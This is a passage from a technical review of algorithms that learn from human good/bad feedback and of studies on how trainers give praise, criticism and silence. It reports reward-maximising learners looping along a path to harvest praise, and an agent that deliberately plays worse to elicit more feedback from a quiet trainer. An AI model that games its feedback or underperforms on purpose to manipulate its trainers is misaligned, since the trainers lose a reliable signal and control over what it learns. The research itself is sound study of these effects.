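Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms with volunteers, who taught a virtual dog to run towards a rat arriving from one of 12 points. The dog's moves had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so the task required no planning. The agents did not use deep networks. In one study, SABL learned the complete behaviour in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent for two algorithms that averaged the feedback as numbers. SABL ran with μ₊ equal to μ₋, so its higher success rate did not come from interpreting silence. It also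 counted only the last press after each move, while the others added up all presses, so it is hard to attribute the difference to one cause.

In a second study, I-SABL succeeded in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent. This is better evidence that inferring strategies helps, although many of the trainers had experience with dogs and rarely punished, which favours an algorithm that can learn from a lack of feedback.

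In a grid with 192 possible tasks, a simulated trainer mostly praised right moves and ignored wrong ones. I-SABL identified the task after 69 steps on average, while SABL took 153 when it assumed that the trainer was equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong moves. When SABL assumed the opposite of the trainer's strategy, it failed in most runs because it treated every ignored mistake as approved. With a trainer who mostly criticised, I-SABL needed 76 steps but only 15 button presses. An agent that interprets silence correctly could save its trainer considerable effort. However, these simulated trainers followed SABL's own equations, and real trainers may not.

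Cederborg and colleagues tested Advise with real people, who were silent about 30 per cent of the time. Advise learned faster when the researchers counted each silence as approval, even when they had told trainers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. However, the recorded moves were better than random ones, and labelling every move "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad". Part of the benefit therefore had nothing to do with the trainers, and the result does not by itself show that people naturally mean silence as approval.

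I-SABL also assumes that a trainer keeps one strategy throughout, so it cannot represent a trainer whose strategy changes. One of Loftin and colleagues' volunteers rewarded every correct response at first and only some of them later, while ignoring mistakes all along. Silence therefore indicated a mistake early in that session but was much weaker evidence of one by the end.

### COACH: better or worse than usual

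Advise and SABL both compare the agent's move with a fixed target. A trainer may instead compare it with how the agent has been behaving, and MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found experimentally that trainers do. They designed COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", for this kind of feedback. It interprets a press as an estimate of the *advantage*:

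A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total future reward it can expect if it follows that policy from state s onward.

Suppose the robot can reach the door across a wet floor (worth 0), by a long dry route (worth 6) or by a short dry route (worth 10). If it always crosses the wet floor, the long route has an advantage of +6 and deserves praise. Once it always takes the short route, the long one has an advantage of −4 and deserves criticism. The short route now has an advantage of 0, because the robot already takes it. An ideal trainer would therefore praise a good move less and less as the robot adopts it.

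Many reinforcement learning agents have two parts: an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates from environment rewards whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. COACH keeps the actor and puts the person in the critic's place. After each action it changes the policy's weights, θ, by:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

Here α is the step size, f is the feedback and π(s, a) is the policy's probability of choosing the action it took. The gradient, ∇π(s, a), is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent updating common actions more often.

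A *softmax* policy gives each action a preference score and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose the robot chooses only between east and north, and both scores are 0, so each move has a probability of 0.5. It goes east and the trainer presses "good", so f is 1. With a step size of 1, the update adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to east's score and subtracts 0.5 from north's. The probability of east becomes e^0.5 ÷ (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or about 0.73. A second approval of east raises it to 0.82. If the trainer had pressed "bad" after the first move, the probability of east would have fallen to 0.27. Pressing neither button makes f 0 and leaves the scores unchanged.

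### What convergence requires

The word "Convergent" in COACH's full name refers to a mathematical result about when its policy converges. For policies of this kind, a known theorem gives the direction in which to change the weights so that the expected future reward rises fastest. MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH moves in that direction on average if the average feedback equals Q(s, a), or Q(s, a) minus any amount that is the same for every action in the state. The advantage satisfies this condition because V(s) doesn't depend on the action. With suitable step sizes, the policy then converges to a *local optimum*, where no small change would improve it, though a very different policy might still be better.

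This guarantee assumes an ideal trainer. To give exact advantages, a person would need to know the probabilities in the agent's policy, which they can only estimate by watching. A single button press also can't express the size of an advantage, although binary feedback can still be correct on average. For example, if east is worth 1 and north 0, east's advantage is 0.27 once the robot chooses it 73 per cent of the time. A trainer who praised 27 per cent of its moves east and ignored the other moves east would match that advantage on average. Few people would do this deliberately, but a trainer who gradually stops praising a familiar move does something similar.

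COACH has no equivalent of Advise's C, so it treats every press as correct. This lets it adapt quickly when the trainer's preference changes. Suppose the trainer praises east five times as an improvement and then sees the robot try north, which is better still. With a step size of 1, COACH gives north a probability of 9 per cent after the five presses, and one approval raises it to 37 per cent. Advise, with a C of 0.8, has odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of east, and one approval for north only reduces them to 256 to 1. But if the press for north was accidental, COACH makes the larger mistake. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) is a later version designed for noisy signals of +1 and −1, and Deep COACH extends the method to deep networks.

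### Eligibility traces

COACH handles late and sparse feedback with an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent decisions. At every step, the agent multiplies the trace by a number λ between 0 and 1, then adds the gradient term for the latest decision. A press adjusts the policy along the whole trace, with older decisions counting for less.

MacGlashan and colleagues used this on a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. The trainer could send +1, −1 or +4, so the signal was not strictly binary. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, and a decision made one second before another counted for about 21 per cent as much. For +4, λ was 0.9999, and a decision made a minute before another still counted for 83 per cent as much. The trainer could therefore use +1 or −1 to judge what the robot had just done, and +4 to approve a whole sequence. To allow for the trainer's reaction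 time, the robot matched each signal to what it had been doing six steps, or 0.2 seconds, earlier.

The same robot showed how TAMER can forget. The trainer used many rapid presses to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this with a single press, it drove forward. One press was much less approval than TAMER had predicted, so its estimate of the approval for staying still fell below its estimate for moving. Under COACH, by contrast, any praise makes the praised action more likely.

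The example depends on adding up rapid presses. If every signal were exactly +1 or −1, praise could not lower TAMER's prediction in this way unless the prediction were already above 1.

### E-COACH and the missing discount factor

COACH's guarantee applies to feedback that behaves like an advantage, but a designer can't choose how a trainer will think. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) therefore analyses three kinds of trainer. The first gives the immediate reward for each action (*reward feedback*), the second gives 1 if the action matches a target policy and 0 otherwise (*policy feedback*), and the third gives the action's advantage (*advantage feedback*).

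They criticize COACH for ignoring the discount factor when it weights its updates. In their example, an agent can go left for a reward of 4 followed by 10, or right for 10 followed by nothing. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left regardless. If γ is meant to be 0.5, it gets a discounted return of 9 when it could have had 10.

The paper's opening summary describes COACH as potentially sub-optimal under all three kinds of feedback, but the detailed analysis finds this problem only under reward and policy feedback. For advantage feedback, it follows MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that COACH should converge.

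Shah and colleagues propose *episodic COACH*, or E-COACH, which counts the steps since the start of the current attempt and multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. It also stops decaying the trace, so each signal applies equally to every earlier decision in the attempt. They prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback:

- **Reward feedback:** the updates add up, on average, to those of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that increases expected discounted reward.
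- **Policy feedback:** an agent that always matches the target collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, and every mismatch removes a term, so the policy with the highest total is the one the trainer wants.
- **Advantage feedback:** the advantages of later actions average to zero under the current policy, so adding them up leaves only the advantage of the action in question.

The result for policy feedback is the most relevant to binary signals, but its proof assumes that the feedback never stops. If training ends when the robot reaches the door, positive circuits can arise again. E-COACH still earned high rewards under all three kinds of feedback in a simulated 10-by-10 grid, so positive circuits do not always trap the agent.

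In general, E-COACH is only guaranteed to converge to a point where the policy stops improving, which may not be the best policy available. Discounting also weakens late feedback. At a γ of 0.9, a press 50 steps into an attempt has about 0.5 per cent of the effect of one at the start, so a trainer who saves their approval for the end of a long attempt would barely influence the agent.

### When the trainer stops praising good behaviour

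Suppose the robot has learned to go east, and the trainer is satisfied and stops giving feedback when it does. Most of the algorithms then leave the policy unchanged. TAMER and Advise ignore the silence as uninformative, while COACH treats it as a signal of 0, which is the correct feedback for a move that has become routine. The main risk is with algorithms that give silence a meaning the trainer didn't intend.

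| Algorithm | What silence after a good move means | What happens to the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Nothing; the agent skips the update | It continues, though feedback in similar states can disturb it |
| VI-TAMER | Approval of 0 | Predicted approval falls towards 0, and another move may overtake it |
| Advise | Nothing; d stays the same | It continues unless the agent's own experience outweighs the earlier praise |
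| SABL, expecting silence after mistakes | The move was probably wrong | The agent loses confidence in it and may switch |
| SABL, expecting silence after correct moves | The move was probably right | The agent becomes surer of it |
| I-SABL | Whatever the trainer's earlier pattern suggests | It may weaken if the trainer used to praise right moves and ignore wrong ones |
| COACH and E-COACH | The move is no better than usual | It continues, and needs no further praise |

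## Studies of how people give good-or-bad feedback

Each of these algorithms depends on assumptions about how trainers give feedback. Researchers have tested these assumptions by having people watch a learner, giving them a way to approve or disapprove, and recording how they use it.

### Praise for actions the agent has not taken

Sophie's Kitchen is a video game in which the player teaches a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. The robot has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people play the game, and all but one succeeded. Players gave feedback by dragging the mouse to choose any value from −1 to 1, so they weren't limited to two values. The robot used a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm with a discount factor of 0.75.

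Players could also click on an object to show that a message was about it. The instructions described every message as feedback, but many players used these clicks to point at what the robot should use next. For 8 of the 18 players, fewer than half of the object messages were about the object the robot had last used. In the clearest cases, players praised an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, which 15 of the 18 did at least once. Thomaz and colleagues count this praise as guidance because the robot had done nothing with the object that deserved praise.

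The algorithm ignored the object labels and treated every message as ordinary reward. Suppose the robot puts down the spoon and the player praises the bowl, meaning "use this next". The algorithm credits the praise to putting down the spoon. TAMER and COACH's corrections for delay wouldn't help, because they assign feedback only to past actions. Many players eventually noticed that object messages had no special effect and stopped sending them.

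In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot so that people could guide it as well as reward it. With a second group of users, the robot learned significantly better on several measures. An interface with only two buttons gives users no separate way to guide, so they may sometimes press "good" for that purpose. It is hard to say how often, because the option to click on objects may itself have encouraged users to point at them.

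### More praise than criticism

On average, 69.8 per cent of the messages in Sophie's Kitchen were positive. Most players already praised more than they criticised in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly, so the robot's good behaviour can't explain this. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were trying to encourage the robot, or gave up on criticism because it produced no visible reaction. Several players said they believed the robot would learn better from praise.

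Praise also outweighed criticism in every condition of the two Tetris experiments in *How humans teach agents*, by Knox, Glass and colleagues. But Ho and colleagues found no significant bias when they asked 39 people to judge single moves by virtual dogs. The average response was −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Those people saw every possible move once, each made by a different dog, and had to respond to all of them, whereas Sophie's players followed one learner and chose when to respond. Part of the praise bias may therefore come from encouraging a familiar learner, or from not responding to its mistakes, although the two tasks also differed in other ways.

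TAMER and COACH both depend on differences between actions, so a trainer who rated every action higher by the same amount would do them little harm. A trainer can't do this with binary feedback, because a good move already gets the maximum of +1. A generous trainer can only add praise by also pressing "good" for mediocre moves, which erases the difference between good and mediocre moves. Advise would count those extra presses as evidence that the mediocre move is the best one.

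### What trainers leave unmarked

In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues studied how people trained a virtual dog to run towards approaching rats. Trainers gave binary feedback, with one level of reward and one level of punishment, or gave no feedback. The researchers called a session *balanced* if the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the incorrect ones. In a *reward-focused* session, the trainer responded to most correct actions but ignored most mistakes. In a *punishment-focused* session, the trainer did the reverse, and in an *inactive* session the trainer usually ignored both.

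The first two studies used volunteers, some of them from online dog-training communities. Later studies paid crowdworkers, who do small tasks online. Adding up the crowdworkers' sessions with a dog, robot, snake or arrow on the screen gives a very different distribution:

| Strategy | Volunteers (227 sessions) | Crowdworkers (519 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 41% | 86% |
| Reward-focused | 55% | 11% |
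| Punishment-focused | 3% | 1% |
| Inactive | 1% | 2% |

Experience with dog training probably explains much of the difference. In the first volunteer study, people with more of this experience were significantly more likely to ignore mistakes. The crowdworkers also earned a bonus if the agent learned well, which may have encouraged them to mark everything. The table also leaves out crowdworkers' sessions in which the agent got less than half of the task right.

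These results support SABL's premise that silence means different things from different people. They also suggest that SABL's advantage depends on who trains the agent. When volunteers were silent, the agent had usually made a mistake, but most crowdworkers left fewer silences to interpret. Hardly anyone used the strategy in which silence means approval, so an agent that treats silence as approval by default may misread its trainer.

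SABL's assumption that a trainer keeps to one strategy was mostly right. Loftin and colleagues compared the first and second halves of 144 training sessions and found that the strategy stayed the same in 122. The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced, in 10 of the 64 sessions that began as reward-focused. These trainers may have started punishing mistakes once the dog was mostly behaving correctly, to protect what it had learned.

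Trainers also pressed the wrong button. About 8.5 per cent of the volunteers' signals were errors, compared with 3.4 per cent in the crowdworkers' sessions with a dog or robot. One volunteer reported "hitting the wrong buttons" at first, and another found it frustrating to get the timing wrong. SABL and Advise both allow for errors at about this rate, but that rate comes from a task in which the correct answer was always the side of the screen the rat was on.

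### The agent's appearance

If people encourage a learner partly out of affection, a more endearing one might get more praise. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* tested this with 14 people and a robot with a tablet for a face. One face had large eyes placed low, like a baby's, and the other had smaller eyes placed higher. For each face, participants watched four recordings of the robot's arm trying to move a soft toy, two successful and two not, and pressed one key for positive feedback and another for negative.

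People rated the robot with the baby-like face as cuter than the other robot, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 2.8. They gave it 2.65 positive signals for every negative one, compared with 1.71 for the other. The difference in feedback was not statistically significant (p = 0.061, testing only for an effect in the expected direction). The robot's gripper also stopped working partway through the study, and people tended to prefer whichever robot they saw first. The paper concludes that cuteness has a "statistical impact" on feedback, which is a stronger claim than its result supports.

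Loftin and colleagues had much more data and also found no clear effect. Crowdworkers used a reward-focused strategy in 14 per cent of sessions with a dog on the screen and 10 per cent with a robot, and the overall mix of strategies did not differ significantly. When the dog cried out after each punishment, 11 of 46 sessions were reward-focused, compared with 5 of 52 without the cry. We would expect a difference in that direction if people felt sorry for the dog, but it wasn't significant either. Nobody has yet shown that an endearing appearance shifts feedback, though it may do so slightly.

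### Judging against past behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on what the learner did before. People recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

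The dog made three attempts, and its behaviour was scripted. It performed at its stated level twice, and then every dog took the alright route. People responded to each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The table gives their average response to the first step of the third attempt, next to the sign that COACH's advantage would have:

| Earlier behaviour | Average response | Advantage of the alright step |
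|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | Negative |

People praised the step when it improved on the agent's earlier behaviour and criticised it otherwise. This contradicts the assumption in TAMER, Advise and SABL that a trainer's opinion of an action doesn't depend on how the agent has been behaving.

COACH explains the change of sign, but not the middle row. A dog that has always taken the alright route is doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is zero. Yet trainers gave it the harshest average response, significantly below zero. They seem to have judged the dog against the shortest route as well as against its own record. The experiment also made it unusually easy to compare the dog with its own record, because the researchers labelled its ability and showed examples of each level beforehand.

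COACH also needs trainers who can tell how well the agent currently behaves. Ho and colleagues found that people are good at this. In two experiments with a dog that improved according to a script, people's daily ratings of its ability had average correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 with its true ability. Their ratings of its day-to-day improvement were less accurate, at 0.44 and 0.49.

An ideal COACH trainer would stop praising a move once the agent always makes it. In the first of these experiments, people still gave correct steps along the path an average of about 0.65 out of 1 after the agent had behaved perfectly for two days. In the second experiment, with 41 people, the agent behaved perfectly for seven days, and the average fell to about 0.43. By then, praise and criticism around the loop roughly cancelled out, whereas earlier the praise had outweighed the criticism. Real feedback therefore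 lies between the constant approval that TAMER assumes and the advantage that COACH assumes.

People don't always give less feedback as training goes on. In Sophie's Kitchen, players sent 0.77 messages per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training. Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall. They attribute the rise to players realising late that their feedback was working, because the robot's learning often became visible only when it started a new attempt. How often people respond may thus depend on whether they think their feedback has an effect, as well as on how well the agent performs. When feedback does decline, the trainer may also be tired, and an algorithm that receives only the feedback can't distinguish tiredness from a reaction to the agent's performance.

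### Praise as communication

Ho and colleagues' earlier experiments showed that people create positive circuits with single moves and with scripted dogs. One objection is that those trainers never saw the circuit cause trouble. Ho and colleagues therefore ran three further studies, each with 180 people, in which the learner responded to the feedback. Every study used six learning algorithms. Two were designed to infer which actions the trainer considered correct, and four to collect as much reward as possible. The trainer had ten game days of up to ten moves each, and after every move pressed one of five buttons, ranging from a shock to a biscuit.

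All the learners learned to stay mostly on the path, but people had much more success getting the inferring learners to enter the house. The reward-maximising learners often walked back and forth along the path, collecting praise. They could be taught, though, as a simulated trainer that punished backward steps and gave reward only for reaching the house succeeded with all six algorithms. Human trainers generally kept praising correct steps even when the learner was exploiting the praise. In the first study, they gave slightly more praise to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. Replacing the dog with a child who had to keep off a white carpet made little difference.

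The result is further evidence against treating approval as a quantity for the agent to accumulate. Some of Knox and Stone's trainers did adapt to far-sighted agents, but in sessions of up to 300 moves. Ho and colleagues' trainers had at most 100 moves to find out what was wrong.

The wording of the feedback scale didn't matter much either. In another experiment, 40 people used a scale of physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, and 40 used a scale of praise and scolding. Positive circuits appeared in the responses of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second. A later paper, *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, reports that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one.

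Communication can still be ambiguous. Ho and colleagues sorted the 39 people who had judged single moves into groups with similar response patterns. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as TAMER and Advise assume. Another 16 judged the square the dog had stepped onto, so they praised any move along the path, even one that led away from the house. Most of these 16 had correctly described the goal beforehand, so few had misunderstood the task. They may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson. An algorithm that treats their praise as an evaluation of the move would learn that moving away from the house along the path is correct.

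### Teachers and critics

Many studies ask people to judge recordings so that everyone can see the same behaviour. Knox and colleagues tested whether people give different feedback when they believe they are only critiquing a recording. Fifty-seven students watched a TAMER agent play Tetris and pressed keys to rate where it placed each piece. Pressing a key repeatedly made the rating stronger, up to 4 in either direction. The researchers told 27 students that the agent was learning from their feedback and the other 30 that they were critiquing a recording.

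The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents learned to play about equally well. A Bayes factor, which measures how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, favoured "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures. Designers therefore don't have to mislead trainers to get good feedback. The finding is weaker evidence about actual recordings, because the agent was learning in both groups, so both saw their feedback change its play, even if one group didn't know why.

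A second experiment tested whether an agent could get more feedback by deliberately choosing worse moves. With one group of trainers, the agent did this whenever their feedback became less frequent. With a second group, it chose worse moves just as often, but in response to someone else's feedback. With a third, it always chose the move it rated best. Across all participants, the three groups gave feedback at similar rates, and the agents that always chose the move they rated best learned to play significantly better.

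Knox and colleagues have only thin evidence that an agent can get more feedback by misbehaving when its trainer stops giving it, though they describe the technique as a way to increase feedback. Misbehaviour seemed to attract more feedback only after the researchers excluded the less successful trainers, leaving groups of 10, 10 and 16, and even then the result was marginally significant (p < 0.1). The extra feedback didn't improve the agent's play.

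### Binary feedback compared with ratings from 0 to 10

A common argument for binary feedback is that people can use two buttons more consistently than a scale. *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 90 crowdworkers, who watched three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half judged each clip as good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. Each person judged 200 clips in a row, and the second hundred was a repeat of the first. The crowdworkers weren't told about the repeat, and three robotics experts in a pilot test hadn't noticed it.

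People who used the two buttons gave the same answer both times for 76.3 per cent of clips. People who used the scale repeated their exact score for only 25.2 per cent of clips, but their two scores were within one point of each other for 58.2 per cent and within two points for 77.7 per cent. When scores within two points counted as the same, the two groups' consistency no longer differed significantly.

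Chance agreement is more likely with binary feedback than with ratings from 0 to 10, even if ratings within two points of each other count as agreeing. Someone who clicks at random on two buttons will give the same answer twice half the time. Someone who picks random scores from 0 to 10 will repeat a score 9 per cent of the time and come within two points 40 per cent of the time. Compared with these baselines, the ratings look no less consistent than the binary answers, though real raters don't use all the scores equally often.

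The binary result also gives a rough estimate of Advise's C, the probability that a signal is right. If mistakes are random, two judgments of the same clip agree with probability C² + (1 − C)², so 76.3 per cent agreement implies a C of about 0.86. The true figure could be lower, because making the same mistake twice also counts as agreement.

The raters' standards shifted too. The robot's behaviour was identical in both halves, but 74 of the 90 people gave noticeably higher or lower feedback on average in the second half, more often higher. After correction for the number of tests, the change was statistically significant for 15 of the 45 binary raters and 27 of the 45 who used the scale. Standards also differed between people. A typical binary rater's pattern of feedback differed significantly from those of 58 per cent of the other binary raters, compared with 84 per cent for people using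 the scale. An algorithm that pools several trainers' feedback without allowing for these differences will mix their standards.

Yu and colleagues then developed a method called STEADY to make ratings usable by algorithms designed for binary feedback. Suppose a generous rater gives good moves an 8 or 9 and bad ones a 6. A fixed cut-off at 5 would turn every rating into praise. STEADY instead sorts each person's ratings into a positive and a negative group, as follows:

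1. It sorts the first 20 ratings by whether they are above or below the person's average.
2. It tries each new rating in both groups, and keeps it in the one that leaves the two groups further apart.
3. It gives the rating a weight. An especially high rating in the positive group counts for more than one close to the negative group, and the reverse applies to low ratings.
4. When a rating could plausibly belong to either group, it moves outlying ratings between the groups to reduce the overlap.

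The agent then receives the positive or negative label multiplied by the weight. The researchers trained one TAMER agent on each person's recorded feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. They used a formula to score each run on a scale from −50 to 14. Agents trained on ratings processed with STEADY scored 4.2 points higher on average than those trained on binary feedback, and 5.1 points higher than those trained on ratings with 5 subtracted from each. Two simpler ways of turning ratings into labels, a fixed cut-off and a moving average, scored 5.0 and 6.1 points lower than STEADY.

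The extra information in ratings gave them an advantage over two buttons, but only after STEADY had worked out how each person used the scale. The two groups took about 29 and 30 minutes, which suggests that rating is not much slower, though time is a poor measure of effort. The comparison used recorded behaviour, so it can't show how either group would have responded to a robot that was improving because of their feedback.

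### Short tasks and simple agents

In most of these experiments, the right answer was obvious (the dog should avoid the garden, and the arm should move towards the button), yet people disagreed with one another and with their own earlier judgments. Both problems are likely to be worse where "good" is a matter of taste. The sessions were also too short to show how people's standards drift over days or how boredom affects their feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues' trainers saw three attempts, and Yu and colleagues' raters worked for about half an hour.

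The learners were also simple. Some followed a script or appeared only in recordings, so feedback had no effect on what people saw next. Others learned with methods much simpler than a deep network. Because a deep agent generalises between similar situations, correcting one move may undo another it had already learned. The trainer might criticise the new mistake, go back to praising the correct move, or decide that the agent is ignoring the feedback and give less of it. Sophie's players changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the robot learned, so people may well teach a deep agent differently from a scripted dog.

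## Experiments with simulated trainers: how much silence, delay and error an agent tolerates

Researchers can program a simulated trainer to be wrong on exactly 20 per cent of presses, or to react exactly one move late, which they can't ask of a person.

### Building a simulated trainer

In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) list more practical reasons for simulating trainers. People are expensive and slow, they differ from one another, and they learn the task as they go, so a second session with the same person doesn't repeat the first. Bignold and colleagues built 36 simulated trainers and ran each one 100 times, which would have taken real trainers 900 hours at 15 minutes a session. Repetition is even more important with deep networks, because their results can vary widely with the random numbers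 used in training.

A simulated trainer needs a way to tell which actions are correct. Bignold and colleagues used Mountain Car, where the trainer can simply approve whenever the car accelerates in the direction it is already moving. For harder tasks, researchers first train an expert agent on the environment reward, and the simulated trainer approves the actions the expert would take. In both cases, researchers can set how often the trainer responds and how often it is right.

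Papers define error differently, so their error rates are hard to compare. In *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), the simulated trainer gives random feedback some of the time. If it picks evenly between two values, half of that feedback is correct by chance, so 20 per cent random feedback means only 10 per cent wrong feedback.

In Mountain Car, a little accurate feedback sped up learning a great deal, and further feedback helped less and less. Performance suffered most at 40 per cent accuracy, when most signals were wrong. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), which studied advice from simulated trainers, likewise found that more frequent advice often made no discernible difference, while more accurate advice did.

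### DQN-TAMER: rare, late and temporary feedback

Arakawa and colleagues simulated a trainer with several limitations. It could signal only +1 or −1, and it responded to a random selection of moves. When they added delay, a signal arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. In some runs, the trainer permanently stopped giving feedback after 30 attempts at the task.

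Their agent, DQN-TAMER, has two neural networks. One is a *deep Q-network* (DQN), a standard method that estimates Q(s, a), the total future environment reward from taking action a in state s. The other estimates H(s, a), the trainer's immediate approval, as Deep TAMER does. The agent takes the action with the highest value of:

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, but α_h shrinks by 0.01 per cent at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps. If the robot's Q is 0.5 for east and 0.7 for north, while H is 0.8 for east and −0.2 for north, east initially scores 1.3 and north 0.5. After about 23,000 steps, α_h is 0.1, and north scores 0.68 to east's 0.58. The trainer's approval therefore steers early exploration, and the environment reward determines the final policy. Since H covers only immediate approval, the robot doesn't learn to repeat a loop of actions to accumulate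 praise, known as a positive circuit.

Arakawa and colleagues tested the agent on two grid tasks. In Maze, it had to reach a goal five squares away on an 8-by-8 grid. In Taxi, it had to fetch a passenger and deliver them on a 5-by-5 grid. The simulated trainer approved any move that brought the agent closer to its current target, with distance counted in squares across and down, ignoring walls. It would therefore criticise a necessary detour around a wall, and none of its settings controlled this error.

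They averaged 30 runs and compared DQN-TAMER with a plain DQN, a DQN that added the feedback to its environment reward, and Deep TAMER, which used feedback alone:

- **Delay:** In Maze, adding feedback to the reward beat the plain DQN when feedback was immediate. With delay, this advantage disappeared.
- **Rarer feedback:** Agents that used feedback learned more slowly when it was rarer, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly.
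- **Departure:** Deep TAMER stagnated once the trainer left. DQN-TAMER kept improving from the environment reward, in both Maze and Taxi.

DQN-TAMER was the most robust of the four, but much of its robustness came from having a second source of information. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent that learns only from approval can do without a trainer. The delay test was also mild. DQN-TAMER assumed that each signal was equally likely to refer to any of the latest three steps. The actual probabilities were unequal, but the delays stayed within that range. A trainer who took five steps to react would have exceeded it.

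Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car in a physical maze, using a camera pointed at a real person's face. A neural network classified the person's expressions, and the car received +1 for happiness and −1 for anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness. The network reversed about 15 per cent of the signals, but the car still learned to navigate the maze. The demonstration had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the person's expressions contributed.

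### Wrong signals and a limited budget

In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), agents that received feedback at every step learned two simulated tasks completely as long as fewer than half of the signals were wrong. This tolerance depends on having plenty of feedback. If an agent followed the majority of the signals for each move, and errors were independent, it would need three signals per move to be right 95 per cent of the time with 10 per cent of signals wrong, and about 65 with 40 per cent wrong.

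*CANDERE-COACH* shows the same effect in deep agents. In Cart Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, Deep COACH eventually learned with 40 per cent of signals wrong if feedback was unlimited. When feedback was limited to 1,000 signals, it lost what it had learned. Even without errors, 750 signals were too few for near-perfect performance.

*CANDERE-COACH* adds a second network that predicts whether the trainer would approve. If 30 per cent of signals are wrong, the algorithm keeps the 70 per cent that best match the predictions and reverses the labels on some of the worst matches. This worked well in Cart Pole at 30 per cent error and less steadily at 40 per cent. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, it reached the success threshold at 30 per cent error but not at 40 per cent.

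The algorithm requires the error rate in advance, and it starts with some error-free labels, about 20 to 25 in Cart Pole and 150 in Lunar Lander. Its performance began to degrade when 30 per cent of these starter labels were wrong too. A designer would therefore need some carefully checked feedback before using an unreliable trainer.

Deep Policy Shaping, Wei and colleagues' deep version of Advise, also allows for wrong signals. Its simulated trainer was an expert network that approved any action whose estimated value was within 2.5 per cent of the best. The trainer gave about 1,000 signals, one every ten steps, and then stopped. To limit the damage from wrong signals, the algorithm gradually moved its feedback-based estimates towards 0.5, where they have no influence.

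Wei and colleagues compared the algorithms in two ways. They first tried ten combinations of settings, such as learning rates, and reported the best. They then averaged the results of 100 random combinations. The table shows how much more reward each algorithm collected over training than a plain DQN:

| Correct signals | Deep Policy Shaping, best settings | DQN-TAMER, best settings | Deep Policy Shaping, random settings | DQN-TAMER, random settings |
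|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +35% | +25% | +16% | +5% |
| 75% | +15% | +1% | +4% | +1% |
| 60% | +6% | +11% | −2% | −6% |

With 60 per cent of signals correct, DQN-TAMER significantly outperformed the plain DQN at its best settings but did significantly worse on average. Finding the best settings took 100 training runs for each algorithm at each accuracy level, which is too many to ask of a human trainer, so the averages on the right are a better guide to what a designer would get. Even these averages somewhat overstate how well Deep Policy Shaping would do, because Wei and colleagues gave it the trainer's true accuracy.

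### Combining trainers of different reliability

When several people train one agent, it can give more weight to the reliable ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* describes an agent that does this by estimating each trainer's accuracy as it learns. The agent compares each trainer's signals with its current estimate of the best action, which is based on its own experience and the feedback. It then updates its estimates of the best action and the trainer's accuracy.

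Suppose one trainer is right 90 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent. Approval from the first multiplies the odds that a move is best by nine. Disapproval of the same move from the second multiplies those odds by another four, because that trainer is usually wrong. An agent that assumed both trainers were 80 per cent reliable would treat the two signals as cancelling out.

The paper tested this in a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers. Their accuracy ranged from 20 to 90 per cent, and each responded 20 per cent of the time. The estimates of their accuracy converged on the true values, and the agent learned faster than one that assumed every trainer was 80 per cent accurate. The agent used a table instead of a deep network.

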